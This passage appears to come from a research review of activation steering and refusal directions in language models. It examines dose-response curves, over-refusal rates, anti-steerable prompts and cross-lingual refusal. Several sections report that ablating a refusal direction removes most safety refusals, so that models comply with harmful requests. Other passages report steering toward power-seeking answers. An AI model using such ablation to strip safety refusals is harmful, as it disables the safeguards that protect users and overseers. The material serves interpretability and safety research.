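Refusal rates in the Llama sweep stayed below the ceiling, and they fit the idea of a shared knob less well. At α = 1, the directions for help with crimes and for incomplete requests produced almost the same over-refusal, 31% and 30%, but they produced different refusal rates on harmful prompts, 60% and 46%. I would not rely on this gap, because each rate comes from 100 prompts and the accuracy figures printed beside the Llama rates don't follow from them. The low end of the Gemma sweep is also puzzling, because over-refusal was supposed to start at 50% but was between 20% and 29% at α = 10. Either weak steering toward refusal made the model refuse less, or the labels used to sort the prompts into pools didn't match how the model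 behaved in the sweep.

The wording of the refusals differed more clearly between directions. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as human, it cited its own limitations in every refusal. Along the main safety direction, it always cited harm or ethics. To check that the topic of the prompts wasn't responsible, the researchers took the prompts used to derive the safety direction and rewrote them as requests on the same topics that were beyond the model's abilities. Refusals citing the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting the safety prompts as unclear requests or as requests for unsupported media had no such effect.

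*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two directions, one for questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer and one for unsafe requests. Steering along either direction generally raised refusal rates, most strongly in Llama models and least in Gemma models, but the models gave different reasons for refusing depending on the direction. A single quantity might therefore determine whether a model refuses, but it can't also determine which reason the model gives.

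### Why removing a direction gives a different answer

Joad and colleagues also ablated a safety-derived direction at every layer. For each category they used 47 prompts that Gemma had refused, so its refusal rate started at 100%. After the ablation, Gemma refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crimes or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 45% of the requests that treat it as human and 34% of the incomplete ones. Llama and Qwen, given the same ablation, refused between 28% and 49% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories, except for incomplete requests, where they refused 11% and 15%. The figures for Llama and Qwen don't show how much the ablation reduced refusals, because the researchers had selected the prompts by Gemma's refusals.

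A further test used prompts that each model did refuse beforehand, and counted how many refusals an ablation removed. The most effective direction that the team tried on all three models came from 32 refused prompts in one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, which the team had filtered using the dataset's refusal labels:

| Model | Safety and content-policy refusals removed | Refusals of impossible or unclear requests removed |
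|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 25% |
| Qwen-7B | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 53% |

The gap is very wide in Gemma and modest in the other two models. The choice of prompts also matters a lot. The direction for the main safety category came from the same dataset, but ablating it removed only 2% of Gemma's refusals. A failed ablation can therefore mean that 32 prompts gave a poor estimate of the direction, rather than that the model has another mechanism for refusing.

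The same caution applies to the paper's claim that refusals share a common core. In its main table, a direction built from all 11 categories in turn removed 70% to 87% of refusals. In the appendix, those figures are for directions built in other ways, and directions built from three prompts per category removed 35% to 46% on average.

Even with perfectly estimated directions, we should expect adding a direction and ablating it to give different results. Suppose two refusal directions, A and B, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding α along A also moves the activation by α/2 along B, and doubling α brings the movement along B up to α. But if a prompt's activation lies along B, ablating A removes only a quarter (0.5²) of its component along B, and the experimenter can't increase the strength of the ablation to remove the rest.

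The way the model combines its reasons for refusing could produce the same asymmetry. Let s be a signal that a request is harmful and c a signal that it is impossible, and let the log-odds of refusal be s + c − 3. The refusal rates are then:

| Request | No intervention | Add 6 to s | Add 6 to c | Set s to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (s = 0, c = 0) | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Harmful (s = 6, c = 0) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 5% |
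| Impossible (s = 0, c = 6) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

Adding to either signal has exactly the same effect, so steering makes refusal look one-dimensional. Although one score determines the outcome of every case in the table, ablation reveals two components, because setting s to zero stops the model from refusing harmful requests but not impossible ones.

Joad and colleagues found roughly this pattern, which is why their ablations don't establish competing pathways. The ablations are good evidence that several signals contribute to refusal, at least in Gemma. But all of those signals push toward refusing, and nothing in the experiment isolates a process that pushes toward compliance.

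Their analysis of SAE features supports the same conclusion. For each of 11 categories, they ranked the 16,384 features at a layer by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. Nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists. The overlap might be somewhat inflated, because they used the same benign prompts for most categories.

### How many directions control refusal

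Wang and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the experimenter uses more directions, up to t of them, and then stops improving, both when adding the directions to produce the behavior and when ablating them to suppress it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted an output as a success only if it was coherent, so nonsense didn't count as suppressing refusal.

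They built directions for two kinds of refusal. For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful and harmless prompts. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they contrasted refusals of harmless questions with answers to them. They then tested ablation on harmful requests and on requests with an instruction to refuse, including harmless questions paired with an instruction to refuse everything.

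In both models, a single direction induced safety refusal nearly as well as larger sets of directions did, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse them. Several methods of extracting the direction worked about equally well.

Even five directions were not enough to control refusal in general contexts. In Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and ablation had little effect in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, ablation did change whether the model refused, but ablating three or five directions also made its output less coherent. When either model was told to refuse everything, ablating the safety directions did little to stop it from refusing.

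Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal in general contexts has a richer geometry. They may be right, but two features of the design could contribute to the result. First, they built the safety directions from prompts and the general ones from completed replies, so both the kind of refusal and the extraction method changed. Second, a model told to refuse everything may decline because it is following an instruction. Its refusal could then depend on whatever makes it follow instructions in general, and it would not be surprising if removing a few refusal directions left that intact. The failure also applies only to the sets of five directions that these methods found, and another set might work.

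Response curves are also harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested such models on 100 harmful instructions that they had all refused. Steering worked less well when the model had to keep its original chain of thought than when it could write a new one under steering. A compliant chain of thought written under steering also affected refusal when the researchers supplied it to the model with steering switched off. They conclude that the chain of thought and the internal activations jointly determine refusal. A dose-response curve for a reasoning model therefore depends on whether the experimenter lets the chain of thought change with the dose. The text could still act through the same internal quantity that steering changes, since the model reads its chain of thought as input.

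### The same vector in chat and in an agent

A steering vector can also be the constant in an experiment, with the setting as the variable. Pinto's comparison of chat and agent settings works this way. In the agent setting, the same request arrives inside a longer prompt with tool descriptions and formatting rules. The experiment covered eight combinations, or cells, of a model and an aim, which was either to raise refusal or to lower it. Six models took part, with about 200 requests per cell. Six cells passed the study's validity checks:

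| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent dose as a share of chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raise refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raise refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lower refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B, lower refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B, raise refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, raise refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |

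The midpoint shifted clearly in every cell but the last. The fitted upper plateaus differed by at most 0.013 between chat and agent. Llama is the only model that needed a larger dose as an agent, and its result is the least certain. When Pinto refitted the curves without the doses above the study's validity limit, the confidence interval for Llama's shift barely included zero.

Earlier work had summarized such comparisons with a ratio, dividing the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat at one dose. A single ratio can't separate a shifted midpoint from a lower maximum. To see why, take two S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1, and give them Llama's midpoints of 4.84 and 5.85. At dose 4, the chat curve stands at 0.30 and the agent curve at 0.14, a ratio of 0.45. An agent curve with the chat midpoint and a maximum of only 0.45 would give the same ratio. The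 two explanations separate only at other doses:

| Dose | Ratio if the midpoint shifts from 4.84 to 5.85 | Ratio if the maximum falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Pinto's measured ratios moved in this way too, often by more. For raising refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was about 10 at one dose and 0.84 at another. A ratio can also obscure a shift in the midpoint. One model's midpoint had moved up and the other's down, but the ratios were 1.00 for Llama at dose 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at dose 53, which makes steering seem to carry over almost perfectly in both.

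A shifted midpoint means that the same vector needs a different strength to produce the same behavior. This matters to anyone who tunes a steering vector in chat and then deploys it in an agent, but we can infer much less from it about mechanism. On the single-gain account, a prompt's threshold is −b/k, where b is its starting log-odds of refusal and k is the gain. A longer prompt with tools could change either b or k. With a gain of 1, lowering the starting log-odds by 1 is enough to move a midpoint from 4.84 to 5.84.

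The two Qwen2.5-7B cells narrow the possible explanations a little. If the agent prompt had only raised the starting log-odds of refusal for every request, refusal would have become easier to raise and harder to lower, but it became easier to move in both directions. Either a higher gain in the agent setting or two drives that each respond more strongly to steering there would explain this.

Pinto tested three simpler explanations and rejected them. Activations in the agent setting were 9% to 14% shorter, which made the same vector relatively larger. That would lower the midpoint in every model, but Llama's rose. The activations' initial alignment with the steering vector also differed between the two settings, and the same dose produced a somewhat different displacement. Both differences would have shifted Llama's midpoint in the wrong direction.

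The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of format, because only the chat prompt included an instruction encouraging compliance.

### A reversal made of broken output

The largest upward shift in Pinto's data turned out to be false. It came from the collapsed sweep already mentioned, which aimed to raise refusal in OLMo-2-7B and was one of the two cells that failed the validity checks. Pinto measured the response as the refusal rate minus the unsteered rate, counting only coherent outputs. In the agent setting, this response reached 0.995, or near-total refusal, at dose 30 and then fell to −0.005 at dose 43. A reader looking for competing pathways might wrongly conclude from this drop that a compliance process had taken over.

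The loss of coherence explains the fall. At dose 30, only 23% of the agent's outputs were still coherent. At dose 43, 2 of 200 were, and the plotted value of −0.005 is based on those two.

The fitting procedure made this worse by giving the greatest weight to the worst point in the sweep. It gave more weight to points with less uncertainty, but it couldn't calculate an uncertainty for a point based on two outputs, so the code substituted the smallest uncertainty it allowed. In chat, no outputs were coherent at dose 43, so that dose dropped out and the chat curve kept its normal shape.

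The chat curve rose, with its midpoint at 16.7, while the agent curve fell, with its "midpoint" at 37.1. Because the curves ran in opposite directions, the +20.4 difference between these values was a false shift. Pinto excluded the cell and doesn't treat the −3.6 from the halfway crossings as a correction, because the data can't support any estimate of the shift.

Pinto followed the usual advice to discard incoherent outputs before looking for a reversal, but the reversal remained because the two outputs left happened not to be refusals. Researchers need to report how many coherent outputs remain at each steering strength, and to stop interpreting the curve once few are left. The prompts that still get coherent outputs under heavy steering are also unlikely to be a representative sample.

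In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, refusal rates rose with steering strength and then fell. They peaked at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5, reaching 90% to 95% in Qwen3-4B but only 40% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B. The paper attributes the fall to disrupted reasoning, which is plausible, but refusal rates alone can't confirm it.

### Steepness across vectors, features and models

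How sharply refusal rises depends heavily on the vector. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared vectors built from different selections of training examples, all steering Llama-3.1-8B toward refusing prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. These are three of them, with 100 prompts at each dose:

| Vector | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 | α = 8 | Degenerate outputs at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
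| Top 128 examples by "gap" score | 22% | 59% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Bottom 128 examples by "gap" score | 25% | 44% | 88% | 93% | 0% |
| Top 128 examples by Min-K%++ score | 22% | 35% | 70% | 92% | 21% |

All three vectors produce similar refusal rates at α = 2 and fairly close rates at α = 8, but at α = 6 the rates range from 70% to 99%. The model, prompts and nominal doses are the same throughout, so the difference comes from the vectors. A vector with a sharper rise may just be better aligned with whatever controls refusal. At α = 8, the vector with the slowest rise also broke a fifth of the outputs, which its 92% refusal rate does not show.

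SAE features vary similarly. *Look Before You Steer* steered with one feature at a time and recorded the lowest dose that raised refusal by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features produced that increase, at doses from 2 to 10. In Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features did so at layer 20, but only 54 of 100 at layer 36. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 did, at a median dose of 5. This dose doesn't quite measure steepness, since a curve can start rising at a low dose and climb slowly.

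The features' directions alone predicted part of the variation. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need smaller doses, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in the strongest case, probably because steering along one feature also pushes its neighbors. If two features have a cosine similarity of c, adding α along one moves the activation by αc along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer. A feature's dose-response curve therefore partly reflects other features, and a steep curve doesn't show that the named feature acts as a switch. The relationship was weaker in Llama, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that had responded.

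The pattern also appears in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, which Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) studied in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They asked Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the user's view. They steered the models with a vector built to control sycophancy, and with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate.

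These three role vectors lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by an average of 0.60 in Gemma at a dose of 2,000, and by 1.93 in Qwen at a dose of 200. Qwen's response per unit of dose was therefore about 32 times as large. Much of that difference arises because activations at the steered layer are smaller in Qwen, so the researchers scaled its doses down tenfold. After adjusting for that scaling, Qwen's response was still about three times as large.

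The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17, yet they had 68% of its effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. As with the refusal directions, different vectors can produce similar average behavior. Kelkar and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the vectors work through different mechanisms.

Steepness also depended on which measure was used. In Qwen, the Skeptic and Judge vectors lowered the log-odds by similar amounts, 1.82 and 1.70, but the share of sycophantic answers fell by 18 percentage points with Skeptic and only 4 with Judge. A yes-or-no answer changes only when the log-odds cross zero, so the same average shift can flip many answers or very few, depending on how it is distributed across the questions.

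### What a sweep needs before its shape means anything

A sweep that skips from one plateau to the other can't measure how steeply the refusal rate changes between them. In some of Pinto's earlier data on lowering refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 72% at dose 4 and zero at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The drop to zero happened somewhere between doses 4 and 8, where there were no measurements, so it could have been sudden or gradual. More doses above 8 would not have shown which.

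Pinto's later study therefore required at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest, and measurements on both sides of the midpoint in each setting. Only one of 25 earlier sweeps that covered both chat and agent settings met this standard. These requirements are the minimum for locating a midpoint. An experimenter needs several doses within the transition to tell a jump from a steep slope.

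The starting rate of a behavior also limits how much steering can change it. Qwen 3 32B gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time before any steering, so even a strong vector could add at most 16 points. Kelkar and colleagues note that this makes it hard to interpret the weak effects of "conformist" roles such as Peacekeeper in that model. Low starting rates limit decreases in the same way, since steering can't lower a refusal rate of 20% by more than 20 points. The four balanced pools that Joad and colleagues used were a sensible precaution, although Gemma's refusal of harmful prompts was already close to its ceiling at the lowest dose they report.

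A model that has stopped making sense can appear to improve on a two-choice test. It picks each answer about half the time, so Qwen's sycophancy rate would fall from 84% to about 50%, an apparent 34-point improvement. Kelkar and colleagues therefore flagged conditions where the rate had collapsed to about one half and the log-odds had approached those under random vectors. At a dose of 500, the Pacifist vector made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth."

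Automatic scoring can fail at high doses too. In *Look Before You Steer*, a search for stock refusal phrases agreed with an independent judge on 78% of outputs overall, but on only 50% at the highest dose. A curve based on such a scorer can bend because the scoring has become unreliable.

Comparisons with random vectors of matched strength show how much of a steering effect depends on the chosen direction, which can differ sharply between models. In Gemma 2 27B, ten random vectors at the same strength as the role vectors lowered the log-odds of sycophancy by only 0.15 on average. The three role vectors had effects 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations larger than that average. In Qwen, random vectors lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average and varied widely, so the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger. Qwen's curve may therefore be steeper partly because steering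 in any direction easily disturbs the model.

Random vectors need to be tested at every dose, because larger doses disturb the model more. Subtracting the random vectors' effect can also change the estimates. Pinto fitted the main curves without this subtraction, then repeated the analysis with it. The conclusions stayed the same in five of the eight cells. In OLMo-2-7B, the downward shift in the dose needed to lower refusal grew from 5.5 to 8.3 under one correction method, and a stricter method gave no usable estimate.

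## How individual prompts respond to the same steering

An average curve can rise smoothly even when a third of the prompts move in the opposite direction. The strict single-gain account rules out such prompts because it gives every prompt the same positive gain. Measurements on individual prompts can therefore provide evidence against the account that an average can't, as long as the differences between prompts come from the model's decision process and not from how the experimenter asked the question or built the vector.

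### Measuring one prompt at a time

Experimenters usually measure how a single prompt responds to steering by running it at several doses, recording the log-odds of the behavior at each, and fitting a straight line. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call the slope of this line steerability. Each of their questions has two possible answers, one of which shows the trait they steer toward. They compute the log-odds at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 by subtracting the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the trait. A prompt with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

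An experimenter can instead record the dose at which a prompt's behavior flips. On the single-gain account, that dose is −b/k, so it depends on both the starting log-odds b and the gain k. The slope estimates k alone, so it is a better test of whether prompts share a gain, but it can be near zero when the log-odds rise and then fall.

An average can hide differences in slope between prompts. Suppose 100 prompts all have a slope of 1, and in another set of 100, half have a slope of 3 and half a slope of −1. The mean log-odds rise by exactly 1 per unit of dose in both sets, although half the prompts in the second set move in the opposite direction. The average in the earlier three-prompt example also hid differences, but those were in the prompts' starting points.

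### Two clusters and the labels on the answers

Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about personality, opinions or attitudes relevant to safety. On some datasets, such as one about willingness to accept changed goals, the slopes formed a single cluster around a high median. Where the median was low, the slopes more often formed two clusters, as on the myopia dataset, which includes questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. On some datasets one cluster lay below zero, and on several, steering had the opposite of the intended effect for almost half of the prompts.

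The model computes the scores for both answers directly, so running the same prompt again at the same dose gives the same log-odds. The split therefore reflects differences between the prompts, not sampling noise.

Much of the difference in slopes between prompts, however, depended on the answer labels. The researchers had randomized whether the trait-matching answer was "A" or "B", and in the personality datasets whether it was "Yes" or "No", so that the vector would not simply encode a label. Even so, steering usually worked better when the matching answer was "Yes", while whether "A" or "B" worked better varied by dataset. In some datasets, these two factors explained a large share of the variance in slopes.

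Tan and colleagues distinguish this from the tendency of language models to favor certain answers. A model biased toward "Yes" starts with higher log-odds on half of the questions, which changes b but not the slope. Here the slope changes with the label. Suppose each unit of dose adds 1 to the log-odds of the trait-matching answer and, as a side effect, 2 to the log-odds of "Yes". The slope is then 3 when "Yes" matches the trait and −1 when "No" does. This produces two clusters, with half of the prompts anti-steerable, and swapping the labels would move every prompt into the other cluster. It isn't clear why a vector built from balanced data would have this side effect, since a push toward one label should cancel out in the average.

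In many datasets, labels left most of the variance unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviors that resist steering may be several separate behaviors inside the model. That explanation is closer to a second mechanism, but they didn't test it. Some of the variation seems to come from the datasets, because those with a wide spread of slopes in Llama tended to have one in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But two models trained on similar text could also have developed similar mechanisms, so the correlation doesn't rule out an explanation inside the model.

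### How many prompts move the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether better training prompts would produce a more reliable vector. For each of 36 datasets, they built seven vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat, varying whether the training prompts contained an instruction, five worked examples, or an answer already filled in. They compared the log-odds at doses 0 and 1 on 500 new questions. Braun (2025) gives a longer account of the same experiments in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

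All seven kinds of vector raised the average log-odds, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the kind of vector, between 29% and 43% of prompts were anti-steerable, meaning they moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even in the six datasets that responded best, where the average log-odds rose by 2.1 to 3.2, between 9.5% and 22.5% of prompts were anti-steerable.

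A vector with no connection to the behavior could also produce the figure of 50%, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the prompts fall into two groups. Braun counts any decrease in log-odds, however small, and such a vector should raise the log-odds slightly on about half of the prompts and lower them slightly on the rest. In the six datasets that responded worst, the average effect was below zero for some kinds of vector, which fits this explanation well. Evidence for two groups would be two clusters of effect sizes clear of zero, as in some of Tan and colleagues' datasets. A matched random control would show how many prompts move the wrong way by chance.

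Comparing the seven vectors shows that whether a prompt is anti-steerable depends on the vector used. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their effects on individual prompts were much less consistent. The effects of vectors built from five worked examples were even negatively correlated with those of many other vectors, so prompts that responded well to one tended to respond badly to another. This variation weakens the idea that certain prompts always engage a second pathway, although different vectors could also affect two pathways in different proportions.

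Resistant prompts differ from anti-steerable ones, but some papers use one name for both. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) describes about a quarter of its prompts as anti-steerable because their log-odds barely moved at ordinary strengths. At a dose of 8, the log-odds almost always shifted, but the text often drifted off topic or stopped making sense. A prompt that needs a larger dose may only have a low gain, and once the text has broken down, the log-odds provide little evidence about either account.

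### Why a poorly fitting vector splits prompts

Braun's explanation is that a single vector fits some behaviors badly. Two measurements of the training activations support it, the first of which is directional agreement. For each training example, the researchers subtracted the activation for the non-matching answer from the activation for the matching one, then calculated the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector. The average similarity is high if the differences point the same way.

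The second measurement is separability. The researchers projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculated

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½(variance of positives + variance of negatives)).

If both groups are bell-shaped, with averages at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2% of the examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher separability were each associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

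Low agreement shortens the steering vector. Individual differences were similar in length across datasets, but in the worst datasets they pointed in such different directions that they largely canceled when averaged. A typical difference in those datasets was more than 4 times as long as the steering vector, compared with about 2 times in the best datasets. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of less than 0.25 and about 0.5, so even in the best datasets a typical difference would point about 60 degrees away from it.

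Some of the link between agreement and effect size may come from vector length alone. Cancellation shortens the vector, and because a dose of 1 adds the whole vector, a shorter one disturbs the model less. It's harder to explain the link with anti-steerable prompts by length, because shortening a vector doesn't reverse its effect.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. They also built artificial activations with a known true direction for the behavior. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of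 0.91 with how well the estimated vector matched the true direction, and was only weakly related to the number of other features active at the same time (−0.33). This supports poor fit as the reason for weak steering. But the artificial activations were built with only one true direction, and the results from real models compare whole datasets, not prompts within a dataset.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between vector separation and steering success across 50 behaviors. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the study measured separation as the gap between positive and negative activations, without dividing by the spread within each group. It also measured success by how strongly the steered text expressed a trait, not how much steering had changed it, so a trait the model already expresses would score well even if the vector did nothing.

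A steering vector that fits some prompts poorly can produce the same responses as a second pathway. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, x and y. For three-quarters of the prompts, the log-odds of the behavior rise with x + 2y, and for the rest they rise with x − 2y. If the training differences point along (1, 2) and (1, −2) in the same proportions, their average is (1, 1). Adding that vector raises the log-odds by 3 in the larger group and lowers them by 1 in the smaller one. A two-drive model gives identical slopes if steering adds 3 to the promoting drive in the larger group, and adds 1 to the promoting drive and 2 to the opposing drive in the smaller group. In the first model, nothing opposes the behavior, and the smaller group's log-odds fall because the vector mostly represents the larger group.

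Braun treats the label effects that Tan and colleagues found as one instance of this problem. Braun acknowledges that all of this evidence is correlational, as do Bhattarai and Alhanai, so something else could be causing both scattered activations and unreliable steering.

### Directions that change from region to region

If poor fit is the cause, the best direction should differ between groups of prompts. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on a dataset about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or changed goals. They sorted the non-matching activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. The cluster vectors were far from the overall vector and formed groups of their own, so the researchers describe ordinary steering as a compromise between the directions that suit different regions.

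Some of that divergence would appear even if there were only one true direction. Each vector is a matching activation minus a non-matching one, and the clusters group examples by their non-matching activations. Any random variation that puts an activation in a particular cluster is therefore also subtracted in that cluster's vector, which pushes the cluster vectors apart.

Their steering results are more persuasive, though uneven. Their method fits a curved surface to the activations and moves along it, so the steering direction depends on where a prompt's activations start. It raised the probability of power-seeking answers in the Llama model by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for an ordinary steering vector. In Phi-3.5-mini it raised the probability of corrigible answers by 93 points, compared with 2. But the ordinary vector did slightly better on corrigibility in the Llama model,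 by 21 points to 17, and the evidence about clusters comes from this case. Ordinary steering also did much better at making Llama's open-ended replies humorous or rude. The best direction probably does vary between prompts in some cases, but the clusters don't explain when the curved method works better.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect different responses from prompt to prompt. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. Each prompt has its own ideal shift, from its current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many examples has a part along that shift and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part carries a mixture of concepts. If the target concept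 outweighs the others, this part helps produce the intended change, but otherwise it can delay or suppress that change.

The mixture of concepts differs between prompts, and an experimenter can't recover it from the activations. A difference of (2, 2) could come from two units each of concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from two units of a single concept along (1, 1). So, according to the theory, one vector can succeed on a prompt where another fails even if both are equally well aligned with the ideal shift, and only the overall trend is predictable. In the theory, the concepts that work against each other are overlapping directions in one space, and they don't have to be processes that can be altered separately.

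There is little evidence on how individual prompts respond to steering. Pinto points out that Gao and colleagues don't report how much sensitivity varies between prompts. In one of their tests, the similarity between prompts' difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with how steering affected the prompts. Their theory predicts this, but so does any theory in which the similarity is irrelevant. The result is also compatible with Braun's, because a property can predict which datasets respond well on average without predicting which prompts will. Pinto concludes that midpoints fitted to many prompts are more dependable than predictions for single prompts.

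### Refusal across languages

The datasets so far ask models to choose between two answers. For refusal in free text, the clearest case of groups responding differently comes from translating the same harmful requests into other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Refusal directions derived from different languages were roughly parallel, and ablating the English direction made models comply in every language. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

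Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three languages that have little training data. The last two columns below express the effect of adding the English vector in percentage points and in log-odds:

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
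| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | −23 | −3.4 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | −47 | −2.4 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | −49 | −2.7 |

Ivanova describes the effect as dramatic in Belarusian and only partial in Bashkir and Tajik, but most of this apparent split comes from the languages' different compliance rates before steering. The rates after steering do look like two groups, yet compliance fell by more than twice as many points in Tajik as in Belarusian, and the shifts in log-odds are fairly close across the three languages. If steering had shifted the log-odds in Belarusian only as much as in Tajik, Belarusian compliance would have fallen to 0.02 instead of 0.01. A real difference in gain may remain, but rounding alone could put the Belarusian shift anywhere from 3.0 to 4.1, and a more varied mixture of prompts in the other languages would also make their shifts look smaller.

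The ablation results support the same conclusion. Without intervention, the model refused 12% of the harmful requests in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik. Ablating the English direction removed about four-fifths of those refusals in Bashkir and nine-tenths in Tajik. So even the few refusals in these languages depend largely on the English direction, which is hard to reconcile with a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

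Weak safety training would explain why the starting points differ. In English, the activations for harmful and harmless requests form fairly distinct clusters, while in Bashkir and Tajik they overlap heavily, so a harmful request may barely trigger the shared refusal mechanism. Wang and colleagues explain failures outside English in the same way, but their figures include an exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clusters were better separated in Yoruba than in German by their standard score, although the unsteered model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

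Two findings favor separate mechanisms. Directions that Ivanova derived from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably control refusal in any language, and ablating the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more in Bashkir. The directions from these languages also aligned best with the English one at different depths, around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik, but Ivanova steered at layer 30. We would expect the first finding if the directions were poorly estimated, since a model that rarely refuses in Bashkir provides few refusals from which to derive a direction. A follow-up to the second finding could add the English vector at those other layers. If this closed the remaining gap, the languages would share a mechanism that operates at different depths. Ivanova also relied on machine translation that no native speaker of any of the three languages checked, so some requests may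 have lost their harmful meaning.

Overall, a shared mechanism with weak input explains the language results better than a separate one does.

### What would make two groups informative

Two groups of prompts are evidence of separate processes only if simpler explanations fail. Four checks test the simpler explanations raised so far.

First, the split should persist in log-odds, where most of the difference between languages disappeared.

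Second, it should hold when the question is reworded and the answers are reordered. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rewording questions without changing their meaning shifted the log-probability of an answer by 2.49 on average, for Qwen1.5-4B on the ARC Challenge benchmark. That is about the size of the average steering effect in Braun's best datasets, although the models and measures differ. Such shifts change a prompt's starting point and therefore the dose at which it flips. Experimenters should therefore compare slopes across rewordings, since a slope can stay the same when the starting point changes.

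Third, the groups should be stable under repeated sampling. Token log-odds meet this condition automatically, but a label based on a single sampled reply might change if the model is sampled again. Ivanova's confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's labels, not from rerunning the model, so they don't show whether the model would treat the same request the same way twice.

Fourth, the experimenter should be able to change one group's response and leave the other's alone.

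| Work | Split in log-odds | Rewording and reordering | Repeated sampling | One group changed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Yes | Fails in part: slopes follow answer labels | Not needed for token scores | Not tested |
| Braun | Yes, as a share of prompts moving the wrong way | Varied the training prompts only; individual effects often changed | Not needed for token scores | Not tested |
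| Raval and colleagues | Clusters of directions, not of responses | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ivanova | Mostly disappears | Translation only | Resampled labels, not replies | No: the English direction affects every language |

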